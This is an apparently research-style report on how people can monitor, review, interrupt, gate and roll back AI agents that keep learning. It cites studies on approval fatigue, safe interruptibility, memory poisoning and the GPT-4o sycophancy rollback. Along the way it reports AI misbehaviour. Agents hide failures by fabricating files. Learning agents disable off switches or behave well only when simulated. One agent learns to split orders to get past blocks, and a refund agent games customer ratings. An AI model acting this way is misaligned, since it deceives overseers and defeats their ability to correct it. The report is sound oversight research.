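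Developers can test the monitor separately from the agent on cases where they already know the answer. OpenAI says it tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents become less useful as models change, because a newer agent may misbehave differently. The simulated attacks should therefore come from the version of the agent now in use.

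Outsiders may soon be able to judge the results. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating without permission, and can themselves be trusted. Monitors may not be trustworthy because companies often build them from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the agents they watch. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations deep access, and METR will assess its monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If the assessors' reports include detection and false-alarm rates, they will fill the main gap in OpenAI's July account, at least for the versions examined.

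## Human supervision of an agent that keeps working

A monitor can raise an alarm, but a person still has to decide what the agent may do, and most people learned to supervise work that ends. When a builder finishes renovating a kitchen, the owner inspects it and takes back the keys. An agent that does the purchasing for a small firm never finishes, so the firm's owner has no completed job to inspect and no obvious moment to ask whether the agent should still have the company card.

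The owner can also lose track of the instructions she has given. Suppose she tells the agent in January to cut costs, in March to avoid a supplier that delivers late, and in June to do whatever it takes to fill a rush order. If the agent buys from that supplier at a high price in September, she may not be able to say whether it disobeyed her. These three instructions stay in force until somebody withdraws them, which people seldom think to do, whereas an instruction for a single job expires when the job ends.

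### The arithmetic of review

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes almost 17 hours a day. One agent would need two full-time reviewers working every day. A reviewer can read a command in 30 seconds but would need longer to find out whether a price is fair.

People therefore have to choose what to check. In OpenAI's illustration of its automatic reviewer for Codex, 7.2% of actions went to review. If an agent took 2,000 actions a day and a person checked the same share, they would review 144 actions, which would take 72 minutes at 30 seconds each. That is manageable for one agent, but reviewing ten would take 12 hours a day.

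| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A single action that is plainly wrong, before it happens | Patterns across actions, and nearly everything once the reviewer clicks by habit |
| Approval by level of risk | Costly or irreversible actions, before they happen | Harm that builds up from many low-risk actions |
| Scheduled review | Habits and trends | Irreversible damage between reviews |
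| Permissions that expire | Authority that the agent no longer needs | Misuse before the expiry date |
| Intervention on alarm | Problems that the monitor recognises | Problems that look like normal work |

Several companies have moved towards basing approval on an action's level of risk. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a classifier that judges each action in context, because the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. Anthropic uses a similar system called auto mode in Claude Code. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. But a classifier like this would probably have allowed each of the refund agent's refunds.

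A scheduled review suits that problem better, since a person who compares this month's refunds with last month's will see the rise. But if an agent goes wrong at a random moment and its owner reviews it once a week, the fault lasts an average of three and a half days, or 7,000 actions, before the review. Reading a random sample is also a poor way to find rare events. A reviewer who reads for an hour a day covers 120 actions, or 6% of the total, and so has a 6% chance of seeing a single bad action and a 71% chance of seeing at least one of twenty.

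An agent that keeps working has no natural point at which its owner renews its permissions, but expiry dates can create one. The owner might let the agent pay existing suppliers for 30 days, after which it has to ask again. Without an expiry date, permissions accumulate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command.

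People can start to renew an agent's expiring permissions without thinking, so each renewal request should show how the agent has used the permission. Letting a permission lapse can also do damage, for instance if the agent loses access to the bank halfway through the payroll. No published study seems to have tested whether people think harder about a permission because it is about to expire.

Intervening only when an alarm goes off takes the least attention while nothing is wrong, and a monitor that pauses the session, as OpenAI's does, gives a person time to respond. But someone has to be available at any hour. That person may not have looked at the agent for weeks, and must work out what it was doing before deciding whether it should continue.

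### Approval fatigue

Requiring human approval for each action may be the weakest of these arrangements in practice, though it sounds like the strictest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and agents, has identified the same weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

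Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

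The testers also blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that they approved. Adding a reviewer like these testers to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Developers might be more careful with their own code than these testers were in a test environment with nothing at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since an agent that asks less often gets more done. But 13.6% is so low that developers could do several times better and still do much worse than the classifier.

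The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect which testers remained, because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. A careful reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each prompt would reach 50 prompts 25 minutes into a 17-hour job.

The classifier's block rate did not change with session length, but misses add up over a long deployment. If an agent tried one such command a week, a classifier that misses 11% would let through about six a year. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The limit of 20 makes sense for sessions that end, but in a session that stays open for months, false alarms alone could reach it.

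People are more likely to reject what an agent proposes when they are judging something closer to a finished product. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans. An owner could therefore have a continuing agent propose a plan each Monday and report on it each Friday.

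Asking people to approve more actions can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests. After that, each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, number of requests − C))

With C = 50 and a set of 125 difficult actions, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent everything. When the reviewer was sent 72% of the actions, 22% got through, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that the curve slopes in the right direction, but real reviewers start far below perfect reliability.

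### Supervision after months of experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

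That may well be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may have been changing a default setting they disliked. The study also provides little evidence about agents that work for weeks. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

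*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

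Yu and colleagues take the drop in comments as a sign of habit, but it could also reflect better code, since developers updated the agents during the year. The stronger evidence for habit is that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, whereas better code should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. The change is modest, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) suggests that it may be too small to show up in simple statistics about the words reviewers use, which would make it hard for a company to spot careless reviewing from the comments alone.

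How well people catch an agent's faults also depends on the kind of fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that failed a visible check, or code with a hidden defect that passed the checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some looked at evidence of a defect and misread it.

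This is a problem for anyone supervising a learning agent, because drift can look like success, as it did with the refund agent. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person described being jolted back into checking after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If an agent makes only plausible mistakes, its supervisor gets no such reminder to check.

### How the supervisor changes

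After months of good results, the owner of the purchasing agent may start reading its weekly summary instead of its orders. This can be reasonable, since checking good work wastes time. But she trusts the agent because of how it behaved months ago, and it may have since learned to behave differently. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) concluded in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires, among other things, adequate knowledge of a system's capabilities and limitations. The owner's knowledge becomes outdated whenever the agent learns something she doesn't hear about.

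Relying on the summary is also risky because the agent writes it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. They recommend checking summaries against the raw logs. The owner can't read a week's log of 14,000 actions, but she can pick ten statements from the summary and look for the actions behind them. She should also pick ten important actions from the log and see whether the summary mentions them, since only this second check can reveal omissions.

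Supervisors may lose the ability to check an agent's work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight.

Their evidence of lost skill is suggestive but limited, and includes developers' own accounts and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. That explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it with practice.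 The reviewers Yu and colleagues followed had months of practice, and they commented less by the end.

Tired supervisors could also make the agent worse. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, a reviewer who approves any plan that reads smoothly will teach the agent to write smooth plans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but don't measure it. It could happen with Cursor's Composer, where a programmer who keeps a bad edit without reading it rewards the mistake.

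A long period without incidents doesn't show that supervision is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers can stop providing real scrutiny long before a failure gets past them. A company can test for this by planting known errors in the agent's output. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than about 14% of errors like these, because a reviewer who missed 14% would catch all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Planted errors must never take effect, and if the agent learns, they must also stay out of its memory, or it may learn from mistakes it never made.

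Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers, having them review related actions in batches, and requiring them to do some of the work without AI. These ideas are sensible, though firms may resist paying people to do work they bought an agent to do. Measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

### An agent that learns from being stopped

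A supervisor who notices a problem can stop the agent. If the agent learns from experience, the stop becomes part of that experience, and the agent may learn to avoid being stopped. Stopping an agent that doesn't learn has no effect on how it behaves next time.

Shutting down an agent while it is learning can teach it behavior nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable agent might learn to disable its shutdown button.

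Their solution treats an interruption as something imposed on the agent's behaviour from outside the task. The agent then acts according to

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the agent would choose action a after history h, and π_INT is the behaviour the operator imposes, such as standing still. I(h) is high when the history contains a signal to stop, and θ is the chance that the stop then takes effect. In the theory, θ starts below 1 so that interruptions don't keep the agent from exploring, and rises towards 1 over time.

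An agent is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it eventually learns to act as well as it could if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

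| Algorithm | Target | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation | Yes |
| Sarsa | r + γ × Q of the action actually taken next | No |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ × Q of an action drawn from the agent's own policy | Yes |

Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next, even if an operator is about to stop it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including one the operator imposes, so it learns to undervalue places where operators stop it. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that a theoretical agent that learns to do well in every deterministic, computable environment can be made safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense.

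The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every situation forever. The approach also assumes that the operator gave the agent a correct reward. A purchasing agent meets none of these assumptions. It can't always recover a payment, nobody wants it to try every action, and people often stop an agent because its reward was wrong.

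Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested several algorithms in a small grid world with an off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Krueger and colleagues' outer loops give reason to worry about the evolution strategy's result. A company that keeps whichever version of an agent finishes the most tasks is also searching for what scores best, and versions that people often stop will finish fewer tasks.

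In another test by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well when simulated and cheat in reality. Q-learning cheated in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Q-learning received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt say it is arguably the better agent, because the developer can see from its failures that the reward is faulty.

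An agent that ignores interruptions in this way won't resist them, but it won't learn from them either. The warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain, and someone would have to keep carrying it back. In the grid world, the algorithms that left the off switch alone also ignored the effects of a drink that made their later moves random. Users of a personal agent usually want it to learn why they stopped it. A developer could keep the stop itself out of the agent's learning and let the user explain the reason afterwards as ordinary feedback.

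That separation is hard to maintain in agents that learn through notes. A purchasing agent whose large orders keep getting blocked might write "split large orders into smaller ones", and choosing between Q-learning and Sarsa would not prevent this. Neither paper studies language models, so both are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how an agent such as a dot or Muse will respond.

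Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions for later work and thought they might need "a completely different solution". An agent that knows it will shut down at 2 a.m. should finish or safely suspend its work first, so it can't act as though the interruption will never come. Expiring permissions and weekly reviews are scheduled too. An agent that knows its authority to pay suppliers ends on Friday might sensibly finish its paperwork on Thursday, or rush through payments that the owner would have refused to approve on Monday.

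### Do slow experiments act as a brake?

Silver and Sutton suggest that the time it takes to learn from physical experience "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement, which gives a reason to hope that supervisors can keep up. Such learning takes as long as the physical events do. For example, a drug that AI helped to design still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight.

Silver and Sutton limit this claim to physical experience, but much of what agents do is digital. AlphaProof, their own example, generated nearly all of its experience on computers, without waiting for physical events. AI self-improvement consists largely of writing software and running experiments on computers, where the supply of computing power sets the limit. Silver and Sutton also want agents to build models that predict the results of their actions, which would let an agent evaluate many plans for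 each one it tries in the world.

Running agents in parallel further reduces how much the wait for real-world results slows learning, but mainly for effects that appear quickly. If N agents share what they learn for T days, they collect N × T days of experience, but none of them observes an effect that takes longer than T days to appear. Ten thousand health assistants would gather about 27 years of experience in a single day. They could quickly learn which message persuades people to go for a walk, but even in a year they could not learn whether those walks prevent heart disease two decades later.

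The delay therefore slows the wrong kind of learning. An assistant can quickly learn to please people because their ratings arrive within minutes, but evidence that its advice is harming them emerges only as fast as their bodies respond. Supervisors have to wait for that evidence too. The delay is a better safeguard where the only useful feedback is slow, as in drug trials.

Human reviewers don't get faster as the number of agents grows. If each assistant needs 72 minutes of checking a day, 10,000 assistants would need 12,000 hours a day, or 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. For digital work, the developer would have to impose any slowdown, for example by letting copies share new lessons only once a month.

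## Limiting, checking and reversing what an agent learns

Making agents wait a month before they share lessons helps only if someone checks the lessons in that time. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues studied went wrong because it learned a single lesson, that customers give good ratings when they get refunds, whether or not they deserve them. A developer could have blocked that lesson before the agent stored it, tested it before it took effect, or removed it after the first bad refunds.

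### Filtering what an agent may keep

A filter checks material before an agent stores it or trains on it. If the agent learns through text, the filter can check the finished note instead of everything the agent saw. If the agent learns through its weights, the developer can remove examples from the training data. The developer can also skip training on any action that a monitor rejected, so that the agent doesn't learn what the monitor flags.

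Filters can work well against attacks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, which checks notes when an agent writes them, when it retrieves them, and when they move from private to shared memory. It cut the success rate of attacks from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another.

The refund lesson would probably pass such a filter, because nobody planted it and it is true. The notes that made agents less careful in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues also contained nothing objectionable. A harmless item can also become dangerous in combination with others. For example, an agent that can already read a user's contacts might add a skill for sending bulk email. The same survey describes a tool, ChainGuard, that checks each new skill together with those already installed, but the tool can't undo anything the agent made before the check.

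### Holding an update until it passes

A gate holds a proposed update back until tests show that it is acceptable. *ETA* (2026), which concerns agents that act in the physical world, gives a clear procedure:

1. The agent proposes an update, such as new guidance for picking up objects. It can't rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules.
2. The software checks the proposal for forbidden content, such as stored coordinates or a way around a safety check.
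3. It repeats the task that prompted the update.
4. It runs other tasks that the agent didn't learn from, and looks for gains and losses.
5. It rejects any update that makes safety worse. If the update passes every check, the software adopts it and records its origin, its version and how to undo it.

The agent that writes an update shouldn't also judge it. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate gate agent returns a failed update with an explanation, and the system abandons the update after a fixed number of revisions. The explanations save work, but they could also teach the writing agent how to get past the gate.

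*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends checking updates for permission and safety first, then comparing usefulness only among those that pass. Otherwise a big enough gain in usefulness could outweigh a loss of safety. The refund lesson would have done very well on usefulness, since ratings went up.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a higher testing threshold for updates that could affect more, so a fact about one code project needs less testing than a change to a shared tool. For larger changes, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends two methods from ordinary software. In a shadow rollout, the new version handles real requests but nobody uses its answers. In a canary rollout, a small share of users get the new version first. The paper acknowledges that stricter checks also delay useful improvements.

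Gates make noisy decisions when they test updates on few tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined 42 tasks that an agent had solved on every attempt. The agent failed four of them (9.5%) after updates that the gate had accepted, whereas the unchanged agent failed 25.9% when rerun. Some of that advantage probably comes from selection, because the gate kept updates that happened to score well. Two runs of the unchanged agent on 10 to 14 tasks could differ by 11 or 12 percentage points, and 17 of the 18 rejected updates fell within the range that chance would produce, so the gate was discarding updates largely at random. The experiment also counted lost abilities, so it provides little evidence about whether a gate catches harmful behaviour.

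A gate can miss harmful updates even when its tests are large. In one benchmark that *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* covers, all 21 setups tested wrote unsafe skills, but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. A gate that checked only for harm in fresh sessions would have approved the other six, whose unsafe skills might be used later. If an automated process tries many updates, some will also pass by luck.

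Gates can also be too conservative. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a gate that compares an agent's new behaviour with its old behaviour will flag the correct update as a fault. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes this problem and recommends separate tests for the behaviour that should change and the behaviour that should stay the same. It also reports that losses were concentrated in a few sequences of updates, so a gate that checks only average performance can miss the agents that got much worse.

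### Limiting the total distance

Suppose a gate allows any update that lowers an agent's refusal rate for harmful requests by no more than 0.1 percentage points. An agent that starts at 99% could go through 500 updates that each lower the rate by 0.1 points, and end up refusing only 49% of harmful requests. To prevent this, the developer has to limit the total drop since the tested version. If that limit were two points, the gate would block the 21st of these updates.

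Measuring from the tested version also reduces the number of requests the test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 98.9%, a tester needs about 160,000 requests for each version, compared with fewer than 800 for a fall from 99% to 97%.

Developers also want limits that cover behaviour they didn't think to test. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible response a:

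D_KL = Σ π_new(a) × ln[π_new(a) / π_tested(a)]

The divergence is zero if the two versions respond identically and grows as their responses differ, but it doesn't distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones. If an assistant that used two greetings equally often now uses one of them 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If the assistant instead goes from refusing 99% of the time to refusing 1% of the time on one request in 10,000, the divergence averaged over all requests is about 0.00045. The change in greeting therefore produces a divergence about 45 times as large as the change in refusals.

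*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests applying a limit of this kind while the agent is writing. The software would add up the divergence between the agent and its last tested version, and let the tested version take over once the total passed a threshold. The agent would then have an incentive to depart from the tested version only where its new knowledge matters most. This is only a proposal, and an agent could do a lot of damage without passing even a low threshold, since changing one word can turn "reject" into "approve".

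The amount of change inside the network is no easier to interpret. *Delta N-gram* (2026), which writes new lessons into a model's built-in memory for short word sequences, measures drift from the original state and requires it to stay within a limit, whatever the gains elsewhere. Safety limits should work this way. But in one test, the model's internal signals for maths questions moved by 41.8% while its maths answers got slightly better, so a strict cap on internal movement could block harmless learning.

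*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating weights after release is that old test reports and outside approvals stop applying. It proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file, and proves that training stays within the permitted region. This would help with version control, but if the model's answers change, the old reports may no longer describe it, even though the file is the same.

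### Recording where a lesson came from

A provenance record shows who or what a lesson came from and what the agent may use it for. It helps investigators trace faults and lets the software limit how the agent uses the lesson. For example, an agent may reasonably remember an emailed request to pay invoices into a new bank account without treating the email as permission to do so.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes AuthMem-Bench, which tests this by giving an agent the same claim from two sources, only one of which has the authority to permit a later action. Adding structured labels that recorded each source's authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, and the agent still completed about 40% of the authorised tasks. Describing the source in ordinary prose helped less. This is an impressive result for such a simple measure, although with zero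 failures in 350 cases the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

Developers can also require several independent sources before a lesson takes effect. In one small test, such a rule blocked all 25 skills that attackers had supported using a single group of sources. But an attacker who controls several accounts could imitate independent support. Honest sources can also agree on a bad lesson. For example, most customers will give good ratings for refunds they didn't deserve.

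Labels are easy to lose. If an agent summarises ten notes into one rule, the rule needs to include the restrictions from all ten. With weight updates, a developer can record which examples were used in a training round, but can't reliably tell which weights store which lesson.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Some bad lessons will pass every check, so developers need saved copies of the agent to return to. Suppose a purchasing agent picks up a bad lesson on day 10 and its owner notices on day 20. Restoring the copy saved just before day 10 removes the bad lesson, but it also removes ten days of useful learning about suppliers and prices.

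The owner also has to find out when the fault began. If the agent has 180 daily checkpoints and the fault never went away once it appeared, the owner can test the middle checkpoint to see which half contains the start of the fault, then repeat within that half. This takes about eight tests. A fault that shows up only on some requests is much harder to date.

A checkpoint has to include everything that affects behaviour. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out that rollback must restore search indexes, dependencies and settings derived from the lesson, as well as the memory or code that people can see. Notes take up little storage, but personal copies of a model take up a lot. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so checkpointing a million personal copies daily would take 54 petabytes a day. A company would more likely store only the changes.

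Deleting only the bad note keeps the agent's useful lessons, but often fails if the agent has already built on that note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites SkillJack, an attack in which poisoned records led agents to write harmful skills. After researchers deleted the records, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills persisted. The survey recommends isolating suspect items before deleting them, since deletion can destroy the evidence that links a note to its copies. Afterwards, developers should repeat the request that caused the harm and report which stores they couldn't check.

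Rollback doesn't undo actions in the world. The supplier still has the money, and the restored agent no longer remembers paying. If it starts again from day 10, it may pay the same invoices twice. The developer therefore needs a log of completed actions that the rollback doesn't erase, and must keep the agent from relearning the bad lesson from that log.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend circuit-breakers that automatically pause learning or roll it back. Pausing seems the better first response to a weak warning, because the agent keeps its useful lessons and learns nothing new while people investigate.

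### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

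Automated evaluations of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. A larger user trial probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured how much people liked the model, which OpenAI had unintentionally trained to be liked.

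The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could reverse the fault in GPT-4o fairly easily because it came from a single released update, not from continual learning. Everyone used the same model, a complete older version was available, and millions of people could notice the fault within days. If a personal agent gradually learned to flatter one user, that user might be the only person able to notice, and might not want it to stop. Even with GPT-4o, rolling back the update couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

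OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a model's release, even when its metrics look good. Both changes address what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This promise is less reassuring, because Carroll and colleagues showed that a system with a longer horizon can gain more by changing what its users want.

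### Safeguards that learn too

A fixed safeguard may fall behind as an agent's work changes. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent's model frozen and let its safeguards learn from each task. The system revises a set of written safety rules, permissions and notes after every task. It also uses a guard, a small model that labels the agent's actions as safe or unsafe and whose weights change only after hundreds of tasks.

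The guard's training minimises

L_clip + β × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term rewards correct labels and penalises a missed danger more than a false alarm. It also removes the benefit of moving too far from the previous guard in one update. The second term penalises distance from the original guard, π_ref, including distance built up over many small updates, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Cheng and colleagues ran the system through 1,024 tasks, many of which included an attack.

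| Protection | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| SHE, an earlier system whose rules learn | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo with nothing learning | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SafeCoEvo with only the rules learning | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo with rules and guard learning | 14.0% | 76.1% |

On 300 new tasks, with learning switched off, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell to 7.67%. The rate was also 7.67% when the guard had not been trained, and 5.67% when it had trained on the whole stream. The difference between those two rates is about six tasks, so most of the benefit on new tasks came from the written rules, which people can read.

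This is good evidence that safeguards can improve with experience, but the test gave them an unusual advantage because the system received feedback after each task on whether the outcome had been unsafe. The refund agent had only customer ratings, and a guard that learned from those would have learned to approve refunds. The agent's own model also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learning guard can keep up with a model whose weights are changing.

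Developers who retrain the agent itself can add safety training to each round. One kind, character training, teaches a model stable values and habits, such as honesty, that should hold in many situations.

Repeating even a small amount of a model's original safety training during later training can help it resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat that safety training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, and the success rate of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 samples from the original safety training, less than 5% of the total, the rate stayed at about 2%.

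But customers' feedback, unlike chemistry lessons, sometimes rewards misconduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) says it is unclear whether character training survives later reinforcement learning, and cites work in which a small share of conflicting training data erased its effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Their training at OpenAI improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Those gains still may not survive months of training on feedback that favours other behaviour, so developers would need to measure the model's character after every round.

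### Text memory or weight updates?

Most of these safeguards work better when an agent stores what it learns as text than when it learns through weight updates. The main argument for weight updates is that they may let an agent learn more.

| | Text memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read a note, but may misjudge its effect | People have no dependable way to read a lesson |
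| Deletion | People can delete one note, but must also find anything built on it | Usually requires an earlier checkpoint or retraining |
| Capability | Picks up instructions and preferences quickly | Seems better at building lasting skills |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In the first test, the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, financial question answering and biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved finance performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared while the model learned biology. SDFT, which trains the weights but pulls each new version towards the last, was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

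That comparison is a little unfair to text memory. GEPA keeps one set of instructions for everything, so new lessons can displace old ones, whereas an agent with a searchable store can keep its finance notes while it learns biology. A separate test was closer to what Dots and Muse do, because the agent's own actions changed the web applications it was using. In that test, a text playbook and training the model's weights both beat the untrained model.

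Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, also found that weight updates caused less forgetting than learning in context and carried over better to later tasks. They tested only one task, so this adds modestly to the evidence.

Some writers nevertheless expect text to be enough. *When Memories Get Good* argues with fair confidence that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in February 2026 that because new models arrive every few months, a company that trains its own lessons into one model has to start again with the next or stay a version behind. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that an agent might learn on the job without doing it the way a brain does, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

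Byrnes disagrees, at least about the hardest work. He argues that learning without limit is impossible unless the weights change. Without such changes, he says, an agent that developed an entirely new field of science would have to keep the whole field in its context, with nothing in its weights to help it understand it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* strongly prefers text but accepts part of this argument, reporting that rewriting a model's instructions doesn't match reinforcement learning on the weights and that one set of instructions may not hold every useful strategy.

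Much of the disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. An assistant that learns a firm's suppliers and an owner's preferences doesn't need to invent a new science, so text memory is probably enough for most agents on sale now. Research agents are a harder case because, if weight updates make them much more capable, competition will push companies to use them even though the safeguards are weaker.

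Developers can influence how strong that pressure is. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* points out that once companies build their tools around readable memories, switching to storing lessons in weights becomes expensive. A developer could also keep new lessons as text, train the useful ones into the next model, and then run a full set of tests on that model.

### Resetting an agent on purpose

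The simplest way to limit accumulated learning is to divide the agent's experience into episodes again. Every month, a developer could return the agent to its tested version and clear its memory except for a short list of facts that the user has confirmed.

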